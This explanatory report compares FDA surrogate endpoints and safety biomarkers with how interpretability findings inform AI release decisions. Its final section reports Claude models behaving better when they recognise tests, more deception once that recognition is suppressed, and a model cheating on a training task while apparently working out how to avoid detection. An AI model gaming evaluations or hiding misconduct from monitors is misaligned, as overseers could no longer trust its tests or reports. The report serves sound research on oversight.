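The best-known study of the results is *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, by Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024). They found 129 accelerated approvals of a cancer drug for a particular use between 2013 and 2023. For the 46 that were more than five years old, all granted from 2013 to 2017, they checked whether confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life.

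| Result | Number of uses |
|---|---|
| Converted to ordinary approval, with longer survival or better quality of life | 20 |
| Converted to ordinary approval, with neither | 9 |
| Withdrawn | 10 |
| Still waiting for a result | 7 |

The split between the two converted groups comes from *Has the FDA lost the plot on surrogate endpoints?* (McIntyre, 2024), an article for the regulatory analysis firm AgencyIQ. Of the 20 successes, seven improved survival but not quality of life, six improved quality of life but not survival, and the remaining seven improved both.

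The FDA often converted an approval based on another surrogate. Of the 48 conversions in the whole period, 19 relied on overall survival and 21 on progression-free survival, which predicts survival well in some cancers and poorly in others. Seven relied on the response rate, the share of patients whose tumours shrink. The FDA made the remaining conversion even though the confirmatory trial was negative. Response rates also seem to be becoming a more common basis for conversion. McIntyre reports that they supported none of 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 and seven of 19 from 2021 to 2023.

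The FDA gave the lung cancer drug capmatinib accelerated approval in 2020 based on its response rate and how long the responses lasted. Two years later it converted this to regular approval using the same two measures from the same study, which had grown from 97 patients to 160. Tumours rarely shrink without treatment, so the study is decent evidence that capmatinib acts against the cancer. But it had no control group, so it can't show whether patients live longer than they would on another drug.

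Conversion to ordinary approval matters because the FDA then has much less power over the company. Edward Cliff said in AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) that it becomes harder to get further trials finished on time and to withdraw the drug. He also warned about trials in different patients. In 30 of the 48 conversions, the ordinary approval was for a different use from the original, often an earlier stage of treatment, so the original patients may never get a clear answer.

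Withdrawals appear to have become faster. For drugs approved from 2013 to 2017, the time to withdrawal fell from 9.9 years to 3.6. Part of this fall is probably an artefact, because a drug approved in 2017 could not have spent 9.9 years on the market by 2023. The time to conversion rose from 1.6 years to 3.6, and the same artefact can't explain that rise.

Starting the confirmatory trial early seems to help. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* found that trials finished sooner when companies had begun them before the accelerated approval. According to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025), companies had done this for 79% of the 102 cancer uses in the study. But companies may start early with the drugs they are most confident in, so the early start may not fully explain the faster finish.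 About a quarter of the drugs still showed low benefit when the FDA converted them to full approval.

### Two approvals the FDA reversed

Bevacizumab, which Genentech sells as Avastin, starves tumours by blocking the growth of blood vessels. The FDA approved it on 22 February 2008 for use with an older drug against advanced breast cancer. In the main trial, the combination had extended the time before the cancer got worse from about six months to eleven, but had not clearly lengthened survival.

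Two later trials found much smaller delays, roughly one to three months, and again no clear gain in survival. The drug also caused serious side effects, including bleeding and holes in the gut. In July 2010 the FDA's cancer advisers voted 12 to 1 to withdraw the drug's approval for breast cancer, and the FDA proposed doing so that December. Genentech asked for a hearing, where the advisers voted 6 to 0 for withdrawal, as The ASCO Post reports. FDA commissioner Margaret Hamburg revoked the breast cancer approval on 18 November 2011.

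Bevacizumab stayed on sale for other cancers, so doctors could still prescribe it for breast cancer. California Healthline's *FDA Withdraws Approval of Avastin for Breast Cancer* reports that Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, planned to keep paying for it.

The second drug, Makena, is a hormone injection for pregnant women who have already had a premature birth. The FDA approved it in February 2011 based on an intermediate clinical endpoint, delivery before 37 weeks. In a trial of 463 women, 37% of those on the hormone delivered that early, compared with 55% on placebo. The FDA wanted to know whether the babies were also healthier.

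The confirmatory trial enrolled about 1,700 women and did not report results until 2019. About 11% of the women in each group delivered before 35 weeks, and serious problems in their newborns were about equally common. The women in the first trial had been at unusually high risk, so supporters could argue that the drug still worked for women like them. An advisory committee voted 9 to 7 for withdrawal.

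In October 2020, the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena. The company asked for a hearing, which took place two years later. Three months after the hearing, Witten sent the FDA's leaders a summary and recommendations (*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing*, 2023). The FDA withdrew Makena on 6 April 2023.

| | Bevacizumab for breast cancer | Makena |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerated approval | February 2008 | February 2011 |
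| Advisers first vote for removal | July 2010 | October 2019 |
| FDA proposes withdrawal | December 2010 | October 2020 |
| Hearing | June 2011 | October 2022 |
| Withdrawal | November 2011 | April 2023 |
| Time from first vote to withdrawal | 16 months | 3 years and 5 months |

These delays came after the trials had produced disappointing results. Makena was available for twelve years, including about four after its trial failed. Because there was no other approved treatment for preterm birth, a divided committee and a determined company could keep the question open. Craven (2023), in *FDA withdraws pre-term birth drug Makena*, quotes Robert Califf, then the FDA's commissioner, calling it "tragic" that researchers had still not found an effective treatment.

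### Amyloid and Alzheimer's disease

Aducanumab, a drug that removes amyloid plaques from the brain, never had a completed confirmatory trial. Its maker, Biogen, had run two large trials with the same design but stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis suggested they would fail. The drug cleared plaques in both trials. When the remaining data came in, patients on the high dose in one trial had declined 22% more slowly than those on placebo, but the high dose had made no difference in the other.

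In November 2020 the FDA asked an advisory committee whether the trials of Biogen's drug aducanumab showed a clinical benefit, and told the members it was not treating amyloid as a surrogate. None of the 11 members recommended approval. On 7 June 2021 the FDA granted accelerated approval, using amyloid as a surrogate after all. The label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. A US House of Representatives investigation later criticised how closely the agency had worked with Biogen.

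The FDA gave Biogen until 2030 to confirm the benefit. Biogen had priced the drug at $56,000 a year, and in 2022 Medicare decided to cover it only for patients in trials. Few people took it. Biogen abandoned both the drug and the confirmatory trial in January 2024, so nobody knows which of the first two trials gave the correct result.

Lecanemab, a similar drug, received accelerated approval in January 2023, also for clearing amyloid. The results of its confirmatory trial were already available. The trial followed 1,795 people with early Alzheimer's disease for 18 months and scored their memory and daily functioning on an 18-point scale. People on lecanemab got worse by 1.21 points and people on placebo by 1.66, so the drug slowed decline by 27%. The FDA converted the approval to a traditional one in July 2023.

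Many researchers doubt that patients or families would notice a difference of 0.45 points, and brain scans showed swelling in 12.6% of people on lecanemab, compared with 1.7% on placebo. Researchers also disagree about whether lecanemab's success validates amyloid as a surrogate. Another drug, gantenerumab, removed some plaque but did not significantly slow decline in two large trials that reported in 2022. Supporters of amyloid reply that gantenerumab removed too little plaque, which implies that the surrogate predicts benefit only above some threshold of removal.

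A confirmatory trial tests one drug, so testing a surrogate takes trials of several drugs. McIntyre describes the problem this creates for regulators when companies rely on the same unproven surrogate. Suppose the FDA approves two drugs based on the surrogate, and then a third drug that changes it fails its confirmatory trial. The fault could lie with the third drug or with the surrogate, and if it lies with the surrogate, the first two approvals are also in doubt. For amyloid, the successes and failures fit a real but modest relationship between clearing plaques and clinical benefit. They don't support treating a new drug as effective simply because it clears plaques.

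### What Congress changed in 2022

Makena and aducanumab were both in the news when Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act (FDORA) in December 2022. The law kept the "reasonably likely" standard and strengthened what follows approval:

- The FDA can require a company to have its confirmatory trial under way before the accelerated approval.
- By the time of approval, the FDA must set out conditions for the trial, which can include a target for enrolment and a completion date.
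- The company must report its progress about every six months, and the FDA publishes information from these reports.
- A company that doesn't pursue the trial diligently breaks the law.
- A shorter procedure replaces the formal hearing. The company can still meet the commissioner or a delegate and appeal in writing, and the public can comment.

The FDA first used the new procedure on Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma. It proposed withdrawal in July 2023 and completed it in February 2024, a little over seven months later. Going from proposal to withdrawal took 11 months for bevacizumab and two and a half years for Makena. Pepaxto was an easier case, because its confirmatory trial had suggested that patients on it died sooner and the company had already stopped selling it in the US. A case in which the company was defending a profitable drug would be a better test of the law.

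### Two drugs for Hunter syndrome

Congress let the FDA decide case by case what "reasonably likely" means, and the agency's 2026 decisions on Hunter syndrome showed how much discretion that gives it. Children with this rare inherited disease lack an enzyme that breaks down certain sugar molecules. One of these molecules, heparan sulfate, builds up in the brain, and in the severe form children gradually lose their mental abilities.

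Regenxbio's RGX-121 is a one-time gene therapy meant to supply the missing enzyme. The company treated 13 children aged 4 to 56 months and measured D2S6, a component of heparan sulfate, in their spinal fluid. A child counted as a responder if the level was below 100 nanograms per millilitre after 16 weeks.

The FDA (2026) refused accelerated approval on 7 February. It had agreed to the trial in principle but had warned Regenxbio about the surrogate throughout development. The refusal letter criticises the 100-nanogram cutoff in particular:

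- Regenxbio had derived it from samples from 51 patients, of whom only seven were Hunter patients from outside its own trial. Four of those seven had the milder form that the cutoff was supposed to represent.
- Nobody had checked it in a separate group of patients.
- Two of the 13 children were already below it before treatment, so their results couldn't show whether the drug had worked.
- Across all the company's studies of the drug, five patients had been below it at least once before treatment, and two of them had profound cognitive impairment.

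The FDA also doubted that the link between D2S6 and mental ability could be tested so soon. Regenxbio had followed most of the children for only 52 weeks. Its own study of untreated children suggested that they may keep gaining skills until about five and a half or six, so a treated toddler who is still learning may not yet have reached the age when decline begins. The agency was also unsure whether all 13 children had the severe form.

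Joseph Muenzer, an expert on the disease who has consulted for Regenxbio, rejected much of this in Fierce Biotech's *FDA details rationale for rejecting rare disease gene therapy from Regenxbio*. He said that laboratories measure heparan sulfate by adding up its components, so the objection to D2S6 was a distraction. He suspected that Vinay Prasad, then head of the FDA's gene therapy centre and a long-standing critic of accelerated approval, was using the letter as a smokescreen. The health department replied that career scientists had made the decision.

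In March the FDA approved another drug for Hunter syndrome, Avlayah, because it lowered heparan sulfate in spinal fluid. This application was stronger. None of the 47 children in the trial had a normal level at the start, but after 24 weeks the level had fallen by 91% on average and was normal in 93% of those tested. The FDA added that a randomised confirmatory trial had already enrolled more than 95% of its patients. Avlayah's maker, Denali, had also measured more components of heparan sulfate and followed some patients for longer, over four years. But a different FDA centre reviewed the application, so differences between reviewers may also have mattered.

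On 22 June, after new leaders had taken over the FDA, Regenxbio announced that the agency now considered the existing clinical data on RGX-121 sufficient for an application. Gardner (2026), in *Regenxbio to resubmit gene therapy as FDA backtracks on another drug rejection*, places this among several reversals of refusals from the previous leadership. Fierce Biotech notes that the agency planned to look at longer-term results, which may have helped. Even so, the evidence alone doesn't easily explain why the agency dropped its demands for more patients and an untreated control group within about four months.

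Two months later the FDA halted testing of RGX-121 for the second time that year. Scans had found masses on the spines of five patients who had received it three to six years earlier (Alvarado, 2026, *Safety concerns spur FDA to again halt testing of Regenxbio gene therapy*). The company called the masses probably benign, and the patients had no symptoms. Measuring heparan sulfate after 16 weeks could not have revealed the masses.

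### Weak evidence against early access

Critics of accelerated approval worry that provisional decisions become permanent without good evidence. They can point to the nine cancer uses that the FDA converted to ordinary approval without a proven benefit to patients, and to Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy. The FDA provisionally approved Elevidys in June 2023 because it raised levels of a muscle protein. In the confirmatory trial, boys on Elevidys improved by 2.6 points on a movement scale and boys on placebo by 1.9, a difference that could be due to chance. In June 2024, the FDA gave it ordinary approval for boys who can walk, partly because of better results on secondary measures.

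Defenders of accelerated approval object to counting missing data as failure. Steve Usdin's BioCentury article *Drive-by analysis of accelerated approval is intellectual malpractice* makes this case against Liu's study. He cited drugs for chronic myeloid leukaemia that have transformed the outlook for patients. The FDA converted them to full approval using blood and genetic tests rather than survival. McIntyre accepts that those tests are meaningful, but replies that researchers had already validated them for that disease. Most surrogates for cancer drugs lack that validation. Liu himself told RAPS, a regulatory affairs society, that early access is good for patients who have few options.

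Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs*, studied 90 uses of cancer drugs that had accelerated approval between 2012 and 2020. They estimated how many Medicare patients received each drug before the FDA converted or withdrew the approval, then applied the survival results from trials. About 179,000 patients got early access, and together they gained an estimated 76,000 years of life, an average of about five months each.

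The gains were uneven. Three approvals, one for melanoma and two for lung cancer, produced 68% of the total. Forty-one of the 90 uses produced no gain, and four appear to have shortened lives. About 45% of the patients received a drug that improved survival, 48% received one that didn't, and the rest received one whose effect on survival is still unknown. Early access cost Medicare an extra $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that US analysts usually consider good value.

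These are model estimates. Naci and colleagues assumed no gain where a drug had no survival data, which could understate the benefits, and they didn't count quality of life. They also assumed older patients in ordinary care do as well as people in trials, which could overstate the benefits. Still, 76,000 years of life is a large benefit, and patients would have lost most of it if a regulator had refused every uncertain surrogate.

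The stronger criticism is that doubtful drugs keep their provisional status too long. The FDA took an average of 16 months to resolve provisional approvals for breast cancer drugs that improved survival and 36 months for those that didn't, so more patients took the drugs that failed. When Naci and colleagues capped early access at 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, the cost per year of life fell by about a third.

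## Biomarkers that warn of harm and can stop a drug

The surrogates used for accelerated approval are evidence that a drug works. Regulators also use biomarkers as evidence that a drug may injure people, and a bad enough result can end a drug's development before it hurts anyone. Halting an AI model because of something researchers found inside it would be closer to this second use. The best-documented case is the QT interval, a measurement of the heart's electrical activity. Since 2005, testing drugs for their effect on the QT interval has helped keep dangerous ones off the market, but it has probably also led companies to abandon safe ones.

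### The QT interval

With each heartbeat, an electrical signal makes the heart's lower chambers contract, and their cells then recharge for the next beat. The QT interval is the time from the start of the signal to the end of the recharging. Doctors measure it on an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity from electrodes on the skin. The interval shortens when the heart beats faster, so researchers correct it for heart rate. In healthy adults, the corrected interval is usually below about 450 milliseconds.

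Slow recharging makes the heart more prone to torsade de pointes, a rapid arrhythmia in which the ECG trace seems to twist around its baseline. It can turn into ventricular fibrillation and kill. Lester, Paglialunga and Johnson (2019), in *QT Assessment in Early Drug Development*, trace the connection to a 1957 report on a family in which four of six children were deaf and had long QT intervals, and three of those four died before they were ten. In 1964 doctors described the arrhythmia in patients taking quinidine, a heart drug. In 1988 prenylamine, an angina drug, became the first drug withdrawn from the market because of it.

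Few people suspected that drugs for minor complaints could cause torsade until autumn 1989, when, according to *QTc prolongation assessment in anticancer drug development*, doctors at a US naval hospital recognised it in a patient taking the allergy drug terfenadine. Terfenadine blocks hERG, a channel that lets potassium out of heart cells as they recharge, but the liver normally converts almost all of the drug into a harmless compound first. *Beyond Body Weight* explains that some common medicines and grapefruit juice interfere with this conversion, so terfenadine can build up to dangerous levels.

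GAO's *Drug Safety* (2001), a report from the US Congress's audit agency, lists ten prescription drugs that left the US market between 1997 and 2000. Four of them had caused torsade:

| Drug | Use | FDA approval | Withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terfenadine (Seldane) | Allergies | May 1985 | February 1998 |
| Astemizole (Hismanal) | Allergies | December 1988 | June 1999 |
| Grepafloxacin (Raxar) | Bacterial infections | November 1997 | November 1999 |
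| Cisapride (Propulsid) | Heartburn | July 1993 | July 2000 |

Ordinary trials are too small to detect such a rare effect. If a drug causes torsade in one patient in 10,000, there is about a 74% chance that no cases will occur in a set of trials with 3,000 patients in total. But an increase in the average QT interval can be detected with a few dozen volunteers.

### The 2005 guideline

In May 2005 the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies from the US, Europe and Japan agreed on common standards, completed a guideline called E14. The FDA issued it that October. Under E14, companies should run a "thorough QT study", usually in healthy volunteers and early in development. The study compares the drug with a placebo, preferably at doses well above those patients will take. It should also include a treatment known to lengthen the QT interval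 by about 5 milliseconds. If the study doesn't detect that known effect, finding no effect from the new drug is very weak evidence that there is none.

An evaluator could set a similar condition for AI models, though this is an inference from the drug guideline. Before accepting a probe's finding that nothing is wrong with a model, the evaluator could require proof that the probe detects a fault of similar size that researchers planted.

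E14 puts the threshold of concern at an average lengthening of about 5 milliseconds, because drugs with smaller effects don't appear to cause torsade. To pass, the company must show with 95% confidence that the effect is below 10 milliseconds. A drug with an estimated effect of 4 milliseconds would pass if the upper confidence limit was 8, but would fail if the study was small and the limit was 12.

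According to the FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), a company whose drug fails the QT study should take more ECGs in later trials, but failing doesn't imply that the drug causes arrhythmias. Drugs that lengthen the QT interval by more than 20 milliseconds are substantially more likely to be dangerous, while the evidence on those that lengthen it by 5 to 20 milliseconds is inconclusive. The FDA can refuse a drug because of a large effect on the interval even if nobody in the trials had an arrhythmia, particularly when existing drugs meet most patients' needs.

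### Safe drugs that fail the test

The guideline seems to have achieved its main aim. FDA's *Impact Story* reports about 450 thorough QT studies since 2005 and states that no new drug has been withdrawn for arrhythmia risk since the studies became mandatory. After four withdrawals in under three years, that is good evidence that the guideline worked, although laboratory tests for hERG also helped by letting companies drop risky compounds before giving them to people.

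The studies cost more than $1 billion in total, and many of the drugs that fail may be safe. *Identification of Drug-Induced Multichannel Block and Proarrhythmic Risk in Humans* explains that a drug can offset the danger of blocking the hERG channel in heart cells by also blocking certain sodium or calcium channels. The angina drug ranolazine, for example, lengthens the QT interval but also blocks a sodium current, and experts classed it as having low or no risk of torsade.

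Under E14, a positive result is a reason for closer monitoring, but *Nonclinical cardiovascular safety of pitolisant* reports that companies often abandon the drug instead. Nobody knows how many safe drugs patients have lost this way, because a company that abandons a drug never finds out whether it would have caused torsade.

In 2013 regulators, companies and academics launched the Comprehensive in Vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA) to predict the arrhythmia more directly. Laboratories measure how a drug affects several heart channels, and a computer model of a human heart cell uses the results to estimate the risk. *Update on ICH E14/S7B Cardiac Safety Regulations* describes two more checks, one on human heart cells grown from stem cells and one on a different part of the ECG.

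CiPA's organisers chose 28 drugs that experts had already graded as high, intermediate or low risk. They used 12 to develop the model, froze it, and tested it on the other 16. *Assessment of an In Silico Mechanistic Model for Proarrhythmia Risk Prediction* (Li, Ridder and colleagues, 2018) reports that the model had an 89% chance of ranking a high- or intermediate-risk drug as more dangerous than a low-risk one. With a second set of laboratory measurements, the figure was 98%.

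Fixing the model in advance made this a fairly demanding test, but it covered only 16 drugs, and their grades rested partly on expert opinion. With the first set of measurements, the model rated metoprolol, a low-risk drug, as intermediate. With the second set, it rated metoprolol correctly but misjudged two other drugs. Li and colleagues suspect that differences between laboratory methods caused the discrepancy, which would make it a problem of analytical validation.

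Regulators have adopted these ideas slowly. ICH first clarified E14 in June 2008 (ICH, *E14 Q&As (R1)*, 2012) and added more clarifications in 2012 and 2014. A December 2015 revision let companies rely on a model of how the QT interval changes with the amount of drug in the blood. Companies can often fit this model to data from early trials and skip the separate study.

ICH made a larger change in February 2022, and the FDA issued it that August as *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2022). A company can combine laboratory, animal and patient data when a standard study isn't feasible, for instance because a cancer drug is too toxic for healthy volunteers. It can then sometimes argue that the drug is low-risk even though it missed the 10-millisecond limit. Models like CiPA's are optional. The original test was therefore still the standard 17 years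 after ICH adopted it, despite wide agreement that it flags too many safe drugs.

### How many alarms are right

Even a sensitive test can give mostly false warnings when few drugs are dangerous. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 drugs in development are dangerous, and that a test has 95% sensitivity (it flags 95% of the dangerous drugs) and 80% specificity (it clears 80% of the safe ones). The test would flag 19 dangerous drugs and 196 safe ones.

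| | Flagged | Cleared |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dangerous drugs | 19 | 1 |
| 980 safe drugs | 196 | 784 |

The test flags 215 drugs, but only 19 of them are dangerous, so about 9% of its alarms are right. It flags nearly all the dangerous drugs and only a fifth of the safe ones, but safe drugs are so much more common that most of the flagged drugs are safe.

A regulator may still have good reason to act on an alarm. Before the test, each drug had a 2% chance of being dangerous. An alarm raises that to 9%, and a clear result lowers it to about 0.1%. For a hay fever drug with plenty of alternatives, a 9% chance that it sometimes kills people is probably too high. But the same alarm might justify only regular ECGs if the drug treats a cancer that is otherwise fatal.

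Stopping every flagged drug would mean losing about ten safe drugs for each dangerous one. That is worthwhile only if releasing a dangerous drug does more than ten times as much harm as losing a safe one.

A second test can improve these odds. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were unrelated to the first test's, it would flag 18 of the 19 dangerous drugs and 39 of the 196 safe ones, so about a third of the drugs flagged by both tests would be dangerous. But if both tests respond to the same thing, as a hERG test and a QT study largely do, their errors will tend to coincide and the second test will add much less.

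### Liver and kidney damage

Liver specialists reduce false alarms by combining two blood measurements. Damaged liver cells leak the enzyme ALT, but many drugs raise ALT slightly without doing serious harm. Bilirubin, a yellow waste product, builds up when the liver can no longer clear it. A drug that raises both has damaged enough cells to impair the organ.

This combination is called *Hy's law*, after the liver specialist Hyman Zimmerman. A patient meets it if ALT is at least three times its upper limit of normal and bilirubin is more than twice its own upper limit, with no sign of a blocked bile duct and no other explanation such as viral hepatitis. Roughly one in ten or more of these patients die or need a liver transplant.

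FDA guidance from 2009 advises stopping the drug for any trial participant whose ALT and bilirubin reach these levels. It treats one Hy's law case in a drug's trials as worrying, and two as a strong sign that the drug will cause severe liver injury in wider use. The expected rate of severe injury is at least a tenth of the rate of Hy's law cases, so two cases among 2,000 patients would suggest severe injury in at least one patient in 10,000. A company could therefore abandon a drug after two participants had abnormal blood tests, even if both recovered.

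ALT is a less reliable sign of liver damage in people with muscle disease, because damaged muscle also releases it. A boy with Duchenne muscular dystrophy can have a high reading and a healthy liver. Glutamate dehydrogenase (GLDH) is an enzyme found mainly in the liver, and muscle damage doesn't raise it. On 12 November 2025, the FDA qualified GLDH to help doctors judge whether a drug has harmed the liver in trial participants whose ALT or a related enzyme is high because of muscle injury. The FDA's *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025) states that doctors should use GLDH together with the standard liver tests, and that nobody has studied it in patients with existing liver disease.

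The applicant, the non-profit Critical Path Institute, had originally proposed a much broader use of GLDH, in healthy people and patients at every stage of drug development, according to the FDA's *Transition Summary Response Letter* (2018). The FDA objected that in people with liver disease, GLDH might rise because the disease was getting worse. The institute later proposed replacing ALT with GLDH in people with muscle injury, but the FDA insisted on measuring both.

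The FDA commented on an earlier submission in 2017, and the project then spent about seven and a half years in the current program, counting from May 2018. The FDA's reviews took almost three of those years. The last review took 23 months, though the target was ten. The applicant spent most of the remaining time preparing and carrying out its plan.

Safety biomarkers are the most common kind in the qualification program, with 18 of the 61 accepted projects that Collins and colleagues counted. The first were seven urine markers of kidney damage, which the FDA and its European counterpart accepted in 2008 for use in rats. Researchers can give rats a harmful dose and then examine their kidneys under a microscope, so they know which animals a marker should have flagged. The FDA did not qualify a panel of six urine markers for early trials in healthy volunteers until 2018.

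Probes that have found planted faults in AI models may be at a similar stage to where the kidney markers were in 2008, though this comparison is an inference too. If so, it could be years before anyone can rely on the probes for ordinary models.

### Whether stopping needs less proof

It seems reasonable to demand less evidence for stopping a drug than for approving it, since a mistaken approval can kill people. The rules do work this way before a drug goes on sale, because the company has to prove its case and the regulator doesn't have to prove that the drug is dangerous. A company that can't show a benefit doesn't get approval, and one that can't rule out a 10-millisecond effect on the QT interval has to do more tests.

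The FDA was similarly cautious about reassuring GLDH results. The institute planned to use a normal GLDH reading to rule out liver injury. For this use, the FDA suggested that the institute show with 95% confidence that the test catches at least 90% of injuries, rather than the 85% the institute had proposed. The FDA's *Qualification Plan Determination* (2020) notes that 6 of 18 patients with cirrhosis had normal GLDH even though their ALT and bilirubin indicated liver injury.

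The evidence is more mixed for drugs that patients are already taking. Cisapride left the market in 2000 even though a study of almost 37,000 patients had found no clear excess of serious heart rhythm problems. *Systematic review: cardiovascular safety profile of 5-HT4 agonists* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.2 to 9.8, so the drug might have cut the risk to a fifth or raised it almost tenfold. No company could win approval with such imprecise evidence of its drug's benefit. According to GAO, grepafloxacin also left the market after relatively few reports of harm, because doctors had other antibiotics.

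Other drugs stayed on sale much longer. Troglitazone, a diabetes drug, caused deaths from liver failure but remained available until the FDA had approved safer drugs with similar benefits. Terfenadine stayed on the market for more than eight years after the first recognised case of torsade. *Drug-drug interactions and QT prolongation as a commonly assessed cardiac effect* suggests that the FDA asked for its withdrawal partly because it had approved a safer alternative, fexofenadine, which the liver makes from terfenadine. How much proof the FDA needed seems to have depended heavily on what patients would lose if a drug were withdrawn.

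The four torsade withdrawals also followed reports of arrhythmias in patients. The QT interval helped explain those cases but was not the only evidence. When biomarkers alone have stopped a drug, it was usually still in development and no patients depended on it yet.

If AI follows the same pattern, an alarm from inside a model could justify delaying its release for more tests, even if most such alarms are false. Withdrawing a model that millions of people already use would need stronger evidence, unless an older, safer version could replace it. This is again an inference, and the decision will also depend on who has the legal burden of proof. Evaluators can't yet do the calculation in the invented example for AI models, because they have too few confirmed faults, other than planted ones, to check their tools against.

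## How interpretability findings enter decisions to release AI models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, examines their activations before release and publishes some of the results. During 2026 it used these results mainly to explain odd behaviour and to check whether its other tests could be trusted. In the releases described below, it never gave an interpretability finding as the reason for releasing a model or holding one back. Other developers may give such findings more weight, or less. European and Californian law doesn't require developers to collect this evidence.

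### How Anthropic decides

Anthropic publishes a *system card*, a long report on its tests, with each major model. According to the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, internal teams test the model for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and another team criticises their report. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the company's safety policy, then decide which safeguards the model needs.

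Release decisions already depend heavily on judgment. One of Anthropic's thresholds is whether a model could fully replace an entry-level researcher at the company. Opus 4.6 scored too high on the automated tests to settle the question, so Anthropic relied mostly on its staff's impressions, including responses to a survey in which none of 16 employees thought the model could do the job.

Interpretability appears in a different part of the card, which assesses whether the model is *aligned*, meaning roughly that it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic calls its use of interpretability methods there an experiment.

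### Suppressing the representation of being tested

Anthropic's researchers tried to find out whether Opus 4.6 behaved well only because it recognised tests. They weakened its internal representation of being tested and ran the tests again.

The researchers first gave the model pairs of prompts. In one pair, the first prompt described a simulated conversation for testing an AI and the second described an ordinary conversation. They used the differences in the model's activations to make four patterns that should represent being tested, and steered the model away from each in turn. They also steered with irrelevant patterns, such as the difference between a train arriving at a station and one leaving it, to check whether any interference at all would change the model's behaviour.

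| What the researchers tested | Effect of suppressing the representation |
|---|---|
| Cooperating with misuse or harmful instructions | Moderate increase, mostly from one of the four patterns |
| Seeking power, preserving itself, deceiving users unprompted | Smaller increase |
| Sabotaging research, framing someone for a crime, blackmail | Stayed near zero |
| Helping to deceive a user, flattery | Stayed near zero |
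| Answering biology questions | No significant change |

The biology questions were a check on whether the model was hiding its abilities. If it had been underperforming because it recognised a test, its scores should have risen.

Anthropic offers two explanations for the increase in cooperation with misuse. One is that Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in real conversations than ordinary tests suggest. The other is that the model may recognise misuse partly by noticing that a request looks staged, in which case the researchers had disabled a useful skill. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which have opposite implications for how far to trust the ordinary tests.

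The reassuring results are also weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers checked the blackmail test with an *activation oracle*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in words. With the strongest pattern suppressed, Opus 4.6 almost never mentioned being tested, but the oracle's descriptions still fairly often contained signs that the model recognised the test. That representation may have remained strong enough to improve the model's behaviour. The experiment had no equivalent of the known effect that a QT study must detect.

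Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), an April report on its next model, Claude Mythos Preview, explains how much weight the company gave this method. Suppression had produced similar results in that model. To avoid being fooled by a model that recognises tests, Anthropic relied mainly on monitoring its own employees' everyday use of the model, because that use isn't a test. It gave suppression second place, as a source of some evidence about extreme or hostile situations that employees rarely create.

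Anthropic conceded that it had no direct evidence that suppression would reliably expose a model that misbehaved only when a situation seemed real, and it hadn't used the method in its most realistic audits. It still judged the evidence from suppression and monitoring together good enough to call the risk of being fooled low. Given the gaps in the suppression evidence, most of the support for that judgment must come from the monitoring.

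Nine days after the Mythos Preview report, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7. Suppressing the model's representation of being tested increased deceptive behaviour more than it had in any earlier model. Anthropic called the result moderately concerning but still released the model. That may have been the right decision, since customers don't use a model steered in this way. But while the E14 guideline sets a limit for the QT interval, no regulator has set one for this kind of result, so outsiders can't say whether Opus 4.7 passed or failed.

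### Comparing versions of a model

Developers save copies of a model as they train it. Anthropic's researchers use a sparse autoencoder to compare these copies and find the features whose activity has changed most. They then read text that activates each of these features to work out what the feature represents.

In Opus 4.6, features related to uncertainty and factual accuracy became more active on tests of honesty. Features for scepticism about supernatural claims became more active on tests of flattery, where a simulated user often makes unsupported claims. Features for AI in science fiction became less active on the staged tests of misconduct, which Anthropic takes as a sign that the model associated those scenarios less with fiction. One feature for spiritual and metaphysical content became more active across many kinds of test, and Anthropic doesn't explain why.

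Anthropic found nothing particularly concerning in these changes. The same method had produced a more worrying result for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. During that model's training, features related to being tested became much more active on alignment tests. A developer who saw only the model's behaviour might have thought training had made it better aligned, when the improvement was partly due to the model recognising tests more often.

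The comparison is more useful for raising suspicions about a model than for showing that it is safe. The researchers inspected the features that changed most, so they could easily have missed a dangerous feature that changed little or was there from the start.

### Translating activations into text

Reading features one at a time is slow, and Anthropic now also uses *natural language autoencoders*. Anthropic trains one copy of a model to describe an activation in ordinary language, and a second copy to rebuild the activation from the description alone. If the second copy succeeds, the description must have preserved much of the information, but some statements in it may still be false.

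Some of the best uses of interpretability so far have been in diagnosing known problems. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes an early version of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English questions in other languages. The autoencoders' descriptions helped researchers find the training data responsible. In another case, Mythos Preview cheated on a training task, and the descriptions suggested that it was working out how to avoid detection.

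During training, Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out that the answer to a geometry problem was 24 and then wrote 48. Anthropic traced this to a feature for producing "48", which was already active while the model was processing the question. The training process had mistakenly rewarded 48 as the correct answer. Researchers could check this explanation against the training records, which makes it much stronger evidence than an unverifiable description of a motive.

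Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes a more systematic audit. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards, and only vetted users have direct access to Mythos. The audit had several steps:

- The company's ordinary monitoring flagged transcripts in which the model's behaviour looked concerning.
- An AI investigator based on Claude compared the model's words and actions with the descriptions of its activations, looking for discrepancies.
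- Claude sorted the discrepancies into groups, and people reviewed them.

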